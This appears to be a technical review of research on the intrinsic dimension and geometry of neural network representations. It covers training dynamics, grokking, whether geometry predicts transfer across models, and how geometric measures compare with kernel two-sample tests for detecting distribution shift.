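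They also chose training images that were far apart. In a loop that kept earlier images available, this reduced the FID at the eighth generation from 75.7 to 44.7. But the selection also favoured real images, because the generated ones lay closer together. In one experiment with faces, real images made up 65% of the selected training set, compared with 12.5% under random selection. The improvement may therefore come partly from the additional real data.

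## Following a model through training and fine-tuning

Researchers can measure a network on the same text throughout training, as its weights change thousands of times. *Less is More* asks whether the mean local dimension of a language model's representations can replace some labelled validation data, which researchers hold back to test a model on new material. The measurement needs no labels and works on the training text.

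### One estimate per token

TwoNN normally gives one value for a whole dataset. *Less is More* uses a localised version that gives each token its own value:

1. Draw M text sequences at random.
2. Collect the last layer's vector for every token in them, not just the last token of each sequence.
3. Remove duplicate vectors and draw N of the remaining ones.
4. For each of the N tokens, find its L nearest neighbours in the sample and apply TwoNN to that small cloud.
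5. Average the N estimates.

For ordinary text, the researchers used M = 7,000, N = 60,000 and L = 128. An estimate for one token, based on 128 distance ratios, has a standard error of at least 9%, but the average over all tokens is much more precise. Because the estimates depend on N and L, the researchers recommend comparing a model only with its own starting value.

According to Osman and colleagues' counting argument, the average combines local estimates for common words with global estimates for rare words. The mix of words stays the same across versions of the model, but each version can group the words differently.

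### Fine-tuning, convergence and overfitting

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower dataset. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of written dialogues. On MultiWOZ dialogues the model had not trained on, the mean local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations of the token estimates. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia, it changed by at most 0.1.

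Fine-tuning on Reddit instead lowered the dimension of Reddit comments and left the dialogues nearly unchanged. In GPT-2, fine-tuning on Wikipedia lowered the dimension of Wikipedia text but raised it on the other two datasets. A drop in dimension therefore indicates what kind of text a model has adapted to. The drop was similar on training and held-out text, so memorisation does not explain it.

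Two further experiments compared the local dimension with performance. In the first, a model called TripPy-R learned to track what a user wants during a dialogue. Its validation loss, which measures prediction error on held-out data, reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches. The share of turns in which it got the user's whole goal right kept rising until about 25,000 batches, when the local dimension also stopped falling. The shrinking learning rate, which usually makes many quantities level off near the end of training, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in longer runs of 50 epochs (passes through the training data) the dimension settled after about 20.

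In the second, a classifier based on the language model BERT learned to recognise seven emotions. The mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 by the eighth. Validation loss also rose after the first epoch, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. They measured only at the end of each epoch, so they could not tell whether the dimension or the loss began to rise first. The later rise in dimension, about 0.75, is also small. In a separate test on RoBERTa, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate raised the estimates by more than one.

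The researchers interpreted validation loss differently in the two experiments. For TripPy-R, the loss stopped improving while the dimension kept falling, and they concluded that the loss was misleading. For the emotion classifier, the loss and the dimension both rose, and they took the loss as confirmation. Yet one measure of the classifier's accuracy, which weights all emotions equally, improved for about three epochs. Someone who stopped training when the dimension reached its minimum would have missed that improvement.

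### When the fall comes in grokking

In the grokking experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197, in which 155 + 88 gives 46. They used between 10% and 50% of all possible sums for training, with five random seeds per setting, and measured the local dimension on the training sums alone. Training accuracy soon became almost perfect in every setting. The local dimension rose for a few thousand steps, then fell in the runs that generalised. With only 10% or 15% of the sums, the model did not generalise and the dimension stayed high.

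The introduction to *Less is More* describes the fall as anticipating grokking, but in the results the fall and the rise in validation accuracy happen at the same time, including in individual runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the fall comes first. The researchers also don't report having fixed in advance how large a fall counts as a signal, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

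Two other studies found the fall well before and well after generalisation. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) tracked the participation ratio in the hidden layers of small networks, including a simple feed-forward network that learned addition modulo 97. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, the weights that turn each number into a vector.

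| Study | Generalisation counts from | The fall counts from | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | Visible rise in validation accuracy | Visible fall in local dimension | About the same time |
| Kazanskii | 99.9% of training accuracy, held for 100 steps | First drop below half the initial participation ratio | Fall at 15,000–25,000 steps, generalisation at 250,000–500,000 |
| Truong | 90% test accuracy | 90% of the remaining fall in effective rank | Fall about 17,000–18,000 steps after generalisation |

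Whether the participation ratio falls before or after the model generalises depends partly on the definitions. Kazanskii counts the fall once the ratio has halved but counts generalisation only at nearly perfect accuracy, which makes the fall look early. Truong accepts a lower accuracy but requires the fall to be almost complete, and looks for that point only after generalisation, so the fall cannot come first. A single run could fit both descriptions. Kazanskii also describes the ratio as staying high for most of training and collapsing near the transition, although it reaches half its initial value much earlier.

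Truong found that the effective rank at the moment of generalisation was three to five times its final value in the feed-forward networks. On addition, it fell from about 50 to 7 in the networks that generalised fastest. Measuring only at the transition would therefore overestimate the final dimension. A separate test with transformers varied only LayerNorm, a layer that rescales each vector. By the time the model generalised, the embedding had completed 87% of its total compression without LayerNorm and 25% with it. The test used few seeds, but the difference suggests that a lead time measured in one architecture may not apply to another.

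### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

A model can also learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025) compared this in-context learning with fine-tuning. The study applied TwoNN to the last token of 5,000 validation prompts per dataset and averaged the estimates over each model's layers.

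Janapati and Ji first fine-tuned two Llama models on 1,000 examples from each of eight datasets, for 15 epochs. The dimension sometimes fell early but generally rose later. This is partly consistent with *Less is More*, because these models tended to overfit after four epochs, and the emotion classifier's dimension also rose during overfitting. In some runs, large gains in validation accuracy coincided with falls in dimension. But on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the dimension of Llama 3 8B rose throughout fine-tuning, which is harder to reconcile with *Less is More*.

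The comparison with in-context learning covered four models, each fine-tuned for four epochs. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the average dimension by 13, while fine-tuning raised it by only 0.6. A higher dimension did not mean better performance, since the fine-tuned models were the most accurate on every dataset. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, their accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 43% for models given ten worked examples.

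The dimension rose with the number of examples up to about five to ten, then levelled off or fell. In five of six tests, the number of examples that gave the highest dimension also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. Janapati and Ji suggest using this peak to choose how many examples to include.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues found the opposite order in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024). For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the highest dimension in any layer was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. They used GRIDE with the 16th and 32nd neighbours instead of TwoNN, so they also measured dimension at a different scale.

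The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Janapati and Ji drew different examples at random for each prompt, so their prompts varied in more than the question, and the variation in examples could raise the dimension by itself. Doimo and colleagues used the same five examples for all questions on a subject. The early layers also grouped these prompts strongly by subject, so a prompt's neighbours probably shared its examples. Giving every prompt the same examples in the same order, then measuring both methods with the same estimator and layers, would test this explanation.

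### Which texts have a high local dimension

Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, kept the dimension estimate for each text instead of averaging the estimates. They represented 2,000 short English excerpts, each ending at a punctuation mark, by their last tokens in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Apertus, three models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They found each excerpt's 1,000 nearest neighbours in a fixed reference set of 15,000 other excerpts, then estimated the dimension from the angles between those neighbours, measured from the centre of the neighbourhood.

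A statistical model then predicted each estimate from 46 properties of the text, such as its length and its share of nouns. These properties explained 25 to 27% of the variation in the estimates at an early layer, 44 to 55% at a middle layer and 26 to 43% at a late one. Removing word frequency from the properties hardly changed the results.

| Depth | Goes with higher dimension | Goes with lower dimension |
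|---|---|---|
| Early | Longer excerpts | No property in all three models |
| Middle | Names; in two models also pronouns, grammatical subjects and sentences built around a verb | Common nouns, longer words |
| Late | Names, grammatical subjects, sentences built around a verb | Common nouns, in two models |

Technical writing generally had a lower estimated dimension than informal or narrative writing. In Pythia's middle layer, for example, the estimate was 44 for a sentence about blood levels of two antibiotics and 199 for an excerpt containing "I've re-discovered my love for Bismuth". Domenichelli and colleagues note that features such as pronouns also vary with topic and genre, so the results do not show that adding a pronoun would raise the dimension.

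The neighbourhoods are also large, each containing a fifteenth of the reference set. The average estimated dimension in Pythia's middle layers was 108 with the main estimator and 27 with Levina–Bickel. Both estimators supported the main result that the middle layers were the most predictable, but the dimension values are uncertain.

The associations appeared early in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In Pythia's middle layer, the 46 properties explained 20% of the variation after 512 training steps and 48% after 8,000. The figure stayed between 50 and 52% at later checkpoints. At 8,000 steps, the number of sentences was by far the best predictor, but word length, pronouns and nouns later became more important. The first available version of Apertus had already trained on 210 billion tokens. From then until 15 trillion tokens, the best predictor was always the share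 of common nouns in the middle layer and the share of names in the late layer.

### Neighbours from a small batch

To compute the localised TwoNN, researchers must pass thousands of sequences through each saved version of a model and search for neighbours among up to 60,000 vectors. Frequent measurement of the small grokking model took 48 core-hours per run. Using the batch that the network is already processing takes less computation, but the points in it are much farther apart.

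Suppose an image classifier trains on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The distance formula for nearest neighbours implies that typical neighbour distances within a batch are about 3.3 times those in the full dataset if the local dimension is 5, and 1.8 times if it is 10. With ten classes, an image shares its batch with about 12 others of its class, compared with 4,999 in the full dataset. An estimate based on 20 neighbours within the batch must therefore include other classes, and it mostly describes how the classes lie relative to one another.

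Houle, Oria and Xu (2026) propose a Nearest Distance Cache in *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations*. For each training example, the cache stores a small number of the nearest distances from earlier batches. In the CIFAR-10 example, each image shares a batch with 127 others per epoch. With reshuffled batches, it is compared with about 2,500 images over 20 epochs, and its closest neighbours among those are much nearer than its closest neighbours in any single batch.

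The network changes during those epochs, so old distances become outdated. If all activations double, a stored distance of 1.5 should now be 3, but it would still rank ahead of a new distance of 2. The method therefore checks a window of recorded distances for change and discards outdated ones, but faster changes in the network should then leave fewer usable distances and make the estimate less local. A change in the estimate could then come from the set of stored distances instead of the representation.

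Houle and colleagues tested the cache on an autoencoder with artificial data of known local dimension and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The cache revealed local properties that single batches did not show. Researchers who use it to monitor training could check it against occasional measurements on a large fixed sample.

### Compression as cause or by-product

A fall in dimension that accompanies generalisation could help cause it, result from it or share a cause with it. Kazanskii went beyond observation by adding a penalty to the training objective:

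penalty = λ_(d*+1) + … + λ_N

Here the λs are the covariance eigenvalues of a hidden layer, from largest to smallest, and d* is the number of directions that are not penalised. The penalty began after 2,000 steps in the feed-forward networks. On modular addition, it reduced the average time to generalisation from 362,100 steps to 6,900. In transformers, it reduced the time from 66,400 steps to 33,000.

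This is good evidence that changing the activations can change when a network generalises, but it does not isolate dimension as the cause. The best setting left 64 of the 128 directions free, while leaving eight or fewer free made generalisation slower and less reliable. The penalty also depends on the size of the activations. For eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 with d* = 2, the penalty is 2. Halving all activations reduces it to 0.5, although the participation ratio stays at 2.9. Kazanskii does not claim that dimension is the only cause. An experiment that changed the participation ratio while keeping the total variance fixed would be more informative.

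The size of activations can also affect the measurements when the network's behaviour stays the same. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) examines which measures depend on the coordinates a network happens to use. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, one can multiply a unit's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. If a layer has two uncorrelated units of variance 1, rescaling one of them this way lowers the layer's participation ratio from 2 to 1.02. Weight decay, often used in training, penalises large weights and so favours some of these equivalent networks over others. It could therefore change the measured dimension without changing what the network computes.

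The relationship between size and dimension also varies by architecture. After generalisation, Truong found a rank correlation of −0.80 between the overall size of the weights and the embedding's effective rank in transformers with LayerNorm, and +0.70 in those without it. Researchers can record the average vector length and the variance of each unit at every checkpoint, then repeat the dimension estimate with all units scaled to the same variance. If a fall in dimension disappears after this scaling, a change in the relative sizes of the units is a likely explanation.

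## Comparing many models: does geometry predict performance on new data?

People who need a pretrained network for a new task usually choose the one with the highest accuracy on its original task. Chou and colleagues tested whether the geometry of a network's representations is a better basis for choosing. They measured the geometry only on images from the training distribution, then checked how well it predicted the network's performance on classes absent from its training data.

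### Similar accuracy, different transfer

They trained convolutional networks from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using five main designs: ResNet18, VGG19, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet. For each design they combined four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds, giving up to 48 networks. They ran this sweep with two optimisers (algorithms that update the weights), SGD and AdamW. All the networks correctly classified more than 99% of their training images and between 88 and 95% of the test images.

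To measure transfer, the researchers froze each network and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its last hidden layer. The probe classified images from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. Some tests used downsized ImageNet images instead.

A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlation between each measure and probe accuracy in 16 combinations of design, optimiser and new dataset:

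| Measured on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio, per class | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Distance between points of a class | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank, per class | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.1 | 0.76 |

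Networks whose classes kept more directions of variation generally did better on new classes. So did networks whose classes were more spread out, with greater distances between points of the same class. The participation ratio was a good predictor in most settings but a poor one for VGG19 and EfficientNet trained with AdamW (0.24 and 0.20). Effective dimension, explained below, reached 0.79 and 0.70 for those two models.

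Test accuracy often strongly predicted transfer to new classes within a single setting, but the direction of the correlation varied between settings. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was negative for eight of the nine designs trained with SGD and positive for all five trained with AdamW. For example, the most accurate VGG19 trained with SGD was one of the worst on new classes.

### Measures weighted by the task

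The participation ratio counts all variation within a class, including variation that never brings the class near another one. Effective dimension and utility come from GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), a framework that gives more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart.

GLUE defines how separable P classes are by whether a linear classifier can still separate them after their representations are projected onto a random subspace. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of subspace dimensions at which the classifier succeeds at least half the time. A lower N_crit means the classes are easier to separate.

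The theory treats each class as the convex hull of its points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For each random direction, it finds the combination of points from the classes that lines up best with that direction, which gives one anchor point per class. The average of a class's anchor points is its centre, and each anchor point is the centre plus a deviation.

Three averages over random Gaussian vectors then describe the geometry. The first, a, is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies in the space spanned by the anchor points, and it equals N_crit. The second, b, is the same quantity for the deviations alone. The third, c, is a reduced version of b that gets smaller as the centres move further from the origin relative to the size of the deviations. Chou and colleagues define

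effective dimension D = b/P

effective radius R = √(c/(b − c))

effective utility Ψ = c/a

It follows that 1 + 1/R² = b/c, and therefore

N_crit = P·D / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)]

because the right-hand side is b divided by (c/a)(b/c), which is a. The formula is an identity that holds for any set of classes, so it cannot fail a test. Its use is to split separability into parts that can change independently.

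For example, two classes with dimension D = 10, radius R = 1 and utility Ψ = 0.8 have a critical dimension of 12.5. Halving the radius lowers it to 5, and halving the dimension instead lowers it to 6.25. But if the utility halves along with the dimension, the critical dimension stays at 12.5. The classes have then lost variation without becoming easier to separate, which the researchers call excessive compression.

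According to the formula, a lower effective dimension makes the training classes more separable, but the networks with lower values did worse on new classes. The researchers suggest that these networks rely on a few features that happen to be enough to tell the training classes apart, such as the grass around cows. They did not test this explanation by examining which features the networks used.

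### Two sets of weights for the same network

The researchers then tried the measures on networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. When one set's effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the combined standard errors, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They tested transfer with linear probes on nine datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft, textures and skin lesions.

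They report 92 correct predictions out of 126, or 73%, compared with 37% for predictions based on ImageNet accuracy. They write that 15 architectures received a prediction, but 126 comparisons on nine datasets implies 14, and the paper's table lists 14. The poster lists a fifteenth, a ResNeXt, with five correct predictions out of nine. Including it would make the result 97 out of 135, or 72%.

The 37% seems to come from all 180 comparisons across the 20 architectures, since 67 out of 180 is 37%. In the table's 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy predicts the better weights 40 times, or 32%.

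A tougher baseline is to choose the older, less accurate weights every time, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric rule was right in seven more. It also favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so its whole advantage comes from the exception, a WideResNet, for which it correctly favoured the newer weights on eight of nine datasets. The geometric rule came from the CIFAR-10 experiments, whereas nobody would have had a good reason to adopt the simple rule in advance. Still, one architecture is little evidence that geometry can predict when newer weights are better.

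The choice of measure mattered less than the main result might suggest. Predictions from other measures, including NC1 and the participation ratio, alone or in pairs, were correct in 62 to 76% of cases. The participation ratio may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers measured geometry on ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class. With that many images, by Chun and colleagues' sampling law, true ratios of 25 and 50 would be measured as about 17 and 25.

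The predictions were worst for large vision transformers:

| Architectures | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 11 convolutional networks | 80 of 99 |
| ViT-B (base) | 7 of 9 |
| ViT-L (large) | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H (huge) | 1 of 9 |

ViT-L had the largest drop in effective dimension of any architecture, from 9.56 to 6.49, but its newer weights did better on five datasets. The transformer pairs also differ from the others in how they were trained. The older weights combine a frozen network, pretrained on a much larger image collection, with a linear classifier for ImageNet. The newer weights come from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. A rule learned from models trained in different ways on one dataset may not apply to that comparison.

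Results also varied by dataset. On pictures of pets, the newer weights were better for 11 of the 14 architectures. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so this task is closer to the original one than the others are. On aircraft, the older weights were often much better, for example 40% against 23% for one of the smaller RegNets.

These differences mattered less when the researchers fine-tuned the entire network instead of only training a probe. On flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although the older set sometimes improved faster at first.

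### Compression and transfer

Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, fog, pixelation and other damage. The classes stayed the same, so the networks needed no new classifier. Accuracy on clean images, rather than any geometric measure, was the strongest predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones, though it did not always work.

Ansuini and colleagues found that image classifiers with a lower local dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images of familiar classes. Higher dimension can still help transfer, because the tasks differ. Suppose two networks distinguish cats from dogs perfectly by the shape of their ears. The first discards everything else, so each class varies in one direction. The second also encodes coat pattern, with equal variance, so each class has a participation ratio of 2. The extra direction doesn't help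 distinguish cats from dogs, and it could cause errors if training data is limited. But only the second network lets a probe distinguish tabbies from Siamese cats.

In Chou and colleagues' results for VGG19 trained with SGD, both relationships must hold in the same networks. Transfer had a correlation of 0.94 with effective dimension and −0.96 with test accuracy, so the correlation between effective dimension and test accuracy must be about −0.8 or lower. The networks with low-dimensional classes were therefore more accurate on CIFAR-10 and worse at transferring to CIFAR-100.

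ResNet18 networks trained with AdamW did not show this trade-off. Their effective dimension and test accuracy both correlated positively with transfer (0.90 and 0.76), so the correlation between dimension and accuracy must be at least about 0.4. Networks with higher dimension therefore tended to perform better on both old and new classes.

Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but generalise poorly, so a higher dimension is not always better. They take it as a sign of richer task-relevant variation only when comparing trained networks with similar accuracy. They do not explain why untrained networks differ, but much of the variation in an untrained network may be irrelevant to any task. Compression would then help at first and do harm only once it removed variation that new classes might need. The comparison with untrained networks also depends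 on the measure, since the untrained network that Ansuini and colleagues examined had a low local dimension.

The number of training classes may affect how much compression is useful. Chou and colleagues cite work by Galanti and colleagues, who found that tightly collapsed classes can transfer well if a network has learned from enough classes with many examples of each. A network needs more features to separate a thousand classes than to separate ten.

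### 260 models and ten datasets

In a comparison published in August 2026, Arputharaj and colleagues found the opposite sign even on new datasets. They ran images from ten datasets through 260 public vision models, calculated several measures that need no labels, and compared each measure with the accuracy of a linear classifier on the same dataset. The table gives rank correlations for their six main datasets. RankMe is a version of effective rank that uses singular values instead of eigenvalues.

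| Dataset | TwoNN | RankMe | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | −0.26 |

TwoNN was the most consistent measure, with a significant negative correlation with accuracy on all ten datasets. The correlation remained significant on five of the six main datasets (all but Places-365) after adjusting for the number of parameters. Measures of how evenly the vectors cover a sphere worked well for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, but not for supervised ones. The rate at which the eigenvalues decay was the least reliable measure. On Flowers-102, its correlation with accuracy changed from 0.31 to −0.29 depending on which eigenvalues the researchers included.

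The researchers computed the TwoNN estimates on batches of images. They also drew 20 random subsamples from each batch, each containing 90% of its images, and the estimates from these had a median relative standard deviation of about 4.5%. This understates the sampling noise, because any two subsamples share at least 80% of the batch. Between batches, the relative standard deviation had a median of 7.6% and exceeded 15% for one in twenty combinations of model and dataset. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise, and the models often differ by much more, but a 5% difference between two models, each measured on a single batch, would be weak evidence of a real difference.

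Two features of the design could explain why low dimension accompanied good transfer here. First, Arputharaj and colleagues measured dimension on images from the new task, whereas Chou and colleagues used images from the original one. Low dimension on the new images may mean that the model already groups them in a way that suits the new classes. On the original images, it may mean that the model has discarded everything the old classes did not need. Second, the 260 models vary much more in quality than networks with nearly equal accuracy. Measuring the same models on both sets of images would show how much each difference matters.

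The sign of the correlation may also depend on whether the measure is local or global. RankMe, a global measure like the participation ratio, correlated positively with accuracy on all six main datasets. The correlation was much stronger within a single family of architectures. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.24 across all models but between 0.60 and 0.90 within families.

RankMe's strength as a predictor probably comes partly from network size. Wider networks have more coordinates, which allows a higher RankMe, and they are often more accurate for other reasons. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of coordinates, its correlations within model families ranged from −0.83 to 0.39. TwoNN also had exceptions, as it was not a significant predictor among ResNets on four of the six datasets.

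### Photographs of eyes

A model's participation ratio on familiar images may not predict its ratio on other images. In *SEEC*, Nahass, Fleishaker and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 4.35 million pictures of single eyes, cropped from public photographs of faces. They trained a ResNet and a vision transformer on up to a million of these pictures, using the self-supervised methods InfoNCE, VICReg and LeJEPA. Their "effective rank" is the participation ratio divided by the number of coordinates, 128.

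LeJEPA gave the highest values for both architectures:

| Evaluation images | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same sources | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| High-resolution public images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Photographs from a craniofacial clinic | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The transformer's participation ratio falls from about 93 to 15. Sample size does not explain this drop, because even the clinical set has more than 35,000 images. The clinical photographs could be less varied, but then one would expect a similar fall in both architectures. The much larger fall in the transformer suggests that it also maps unfamiliar images into fewer directions.

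A high ratio did not guarantee the best performance. Among the transformers, InfoNCE had the smallest error when a probe located parts of the eye in a new dataset (4.2 pixels, versus 4.4 for LeJEPA). In a separate test with five groups of diseases, frozen transformers trained with InfoNCE reached 91% accuracy and those trained with LeJEPA reached 88%, a difference of about four images in a test set of only about 127. The difference between architectures is somewhat clearer. The ResNet kept the higher ratio on clinical photographs but classified only 83% of the disease images correctly.

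Nahass and colleagues conclude that geometry does not always predict usefulness. However, they computed the participation ratio on the output of a small extra network used during training and ran the probes on the main network's features. The two can differ in geometry, so part of the mismatch may come from measuring different layers. LeJEPA also trains this output to have equal variance in all directions, so a high ratio on familiar images is unsurprising.

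### Choosing a model and changing one

A correlation across models can justify using geometry to rank candidates that resemble those already tested. It is hard to judge how much further the correlation extends, because the tested models are often related. Eight of the 14 architectures in Chou and colleagues' table are RegNets, and the newer weights often come from similar improvements to training. One such improvement could have lowered both effective dimension and transfer in many of the models. If so, the 126 comparisons provide much less evidence than 126 independent ones.

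The CIFAR-10 experiments have a similar limitation. The networks differed in learning rate and weight decay, which may have affected geometry and transfer separately. Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed would rule out that explanation, but three seeds per setting are too few for a good comparison.

The correlation also doesn't imply that raising a model's dimension would improve it. For example, adding weak noise to every unit raises the participation ratio but gives a probe no new information. Experiments that change how networks train provide better evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that encouraging varied and uncorrelated features improved performance on new data. But such training can change much more than dimension, so the result is stronger evidence that the method works than that higher dimension caused the improvement.

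If labelled examples of the new task are available, training a linear probe on each candidate model tests transfer directly. Geometry is most useful when there are no labelled examples, and the safest comparison is then between versions of one architecture, measured at the same layer on the same images.

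## Detecting a change: geometric measures against statistical tests

A model's representations of last month's images and this month's can have the same participation ratio, local dimension and class spread even if the images have changed a great deal. Statistical tests that compare the two distributions directly can detect changes that these three measures miss.

### Changes that leave the measures the same

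The simplest case is a shift of the whole cloud. Adding 10 to unit 1 for all eight digits doesn't change the spread, the participation ratio or the local dimension, but a classifier trained on the original activations might now fail. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) measures such a shift separately, as the distance between the two means divided by the square root of the first cloud's total variance. For the digits this is 10/√12, or about 2.9.

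A rotation of the cloud into new directions also leaves the participation ratio unchanged. Suppose last month's photographs varied mainly in lighting and this month's vary equally strongly in camera angle. If the extractor represents the two properties along perpendicular directions, the cloud has turned without changing shape. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency*, compare the directions. They match the five leading eigenvectors of two clouds by rank and add up the absolute inner products, so the score is 5 if all the directions agree and 0 if every matched pair is perpendicular. However, if two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap their order and lower the score from 5 to 3.

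Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, construct a case in which every activation changes sign. All distances, and therefore all three measures, stay the same, but the language model's output changes from nearly equal probabilities for all words to a probability near 1 for a single word.

In a third case, only the local dimension changes. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compares a filled ball with a hollow shell. In a three-dimensional ball of radius 1, the mean squared distance from the centre is 3/5, so a shell of radius √0.6 (about 0.77) has the same covariance matrix. Both have a total variance of 0.6 and a participation ratio of 3, but the local dimension falls from 3 in the ball to 2 in the shell.

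A drop of one dimension is hard to detect in higher dimensions. With 200 points in ten dimensions, a TwoNN estimate has a standard error of at least 0.7, so the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 1. Edge effects also lower the estimate for the ball, bringing it closer to the estimate for the shell.

None of the three measures can distinguish the two shapes in Kaleche's other example. One is a flat ring whose inner radius is about 30% of its outer radius, with points at every radius in between equally likely. The other is a filled disc, sized so that it has the same mean, covariance matrix and average fourth power of the distance from the centre. Both shapes are two-dimensional at every interior point.

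### The kernel test

A two-sample test starts from the assumption that two samples come from the same distribution and calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would then arise by chance. One widely used measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits to Gretton and colleagues in 2012. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is

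k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the bandwidth. The similarity is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points many bandwidths apart. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = (average k within sample 1) + (average k within sample 2) − 2 × (average k between samples)

The within-sample averages leave out each point's similarity to itself. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. To judge whether this is large, researchers pool the points, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate MMD², perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the observed one.

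For a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, a property that *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) describes for the wider class of "characteristic" kernels. MMD therefore registers all four changes in the table, given enough data:

| Change | Spread | Participation ratio | Local dimension | FID | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
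| Shift of the whole cloud | Same | Same | Same | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Rotation into new directions | Same | Same | Same | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Ball to shell, equal covariance | Same | Same | Falls by 1 | 0 | Above 0 |
| Disc to matching ring | Same | Same | Same | 0 | Above 0 |

How much data it needs depends on the bandwidth. If σ is much larger than the distances between points, expanding the exponential gives

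MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / σ²

so a wide kernel mostly compares the means. If the means are equal, the leading term compares the covariance matrices and shrinks as 1/σ⁴. For the ball and the shell, that term vanishes too, and the first one left shrinks as 1/σ⁸. Doubling a wide bandwidth therefore makes the signal 256 times smaller, while the noise from chance differences between sample means becomes only four times smaller. A very narrow kernel has the opposite problem, because almost every pair of points then has a similarity near zero.

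Researchers often set σ to the median distance between points, which can be much too large. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) reports a test of MMD on pairs of two-dimensional normal distributions whose means were 0.2 apart. With 150 points per sample, MMD correctly identified a pair with variance 0.10 as differing more than a pair with variance 0.30 in 90% of trials when σ was 0.3 times the median distance, 33% at the median and 4% at twice the median. This fits the expansion, since both pairs had the same distance between means.

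### Benchmarks for detecting shifts

In *Failing Loudly*, an influential early study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared shift tests on learned representations. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by adding noise, rotating and zooming, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. With 1,000 test images, the best method detected 70% of the shifts. It tested each of a classifier's ten output probabilities separately and corrected for the number of tests. MMD detected 61% using the codes of an autoencoder with random weights and 55% using raw pixels. They always set MMD's bandwidth from the median distance, so the comparison may understate how well MMD can detect shifts.

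Shifts that altered fewer images were much harder to detect. The best method detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten.

Some detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the tests found a clear difference between two samples that showed the same objects from opposite sides, but a classifier remained accurate on both. The tests even found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, where the 6s lean at slightly different angles. According to *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), much work on shift detection is not aimed specifically at shifts that affect performance.

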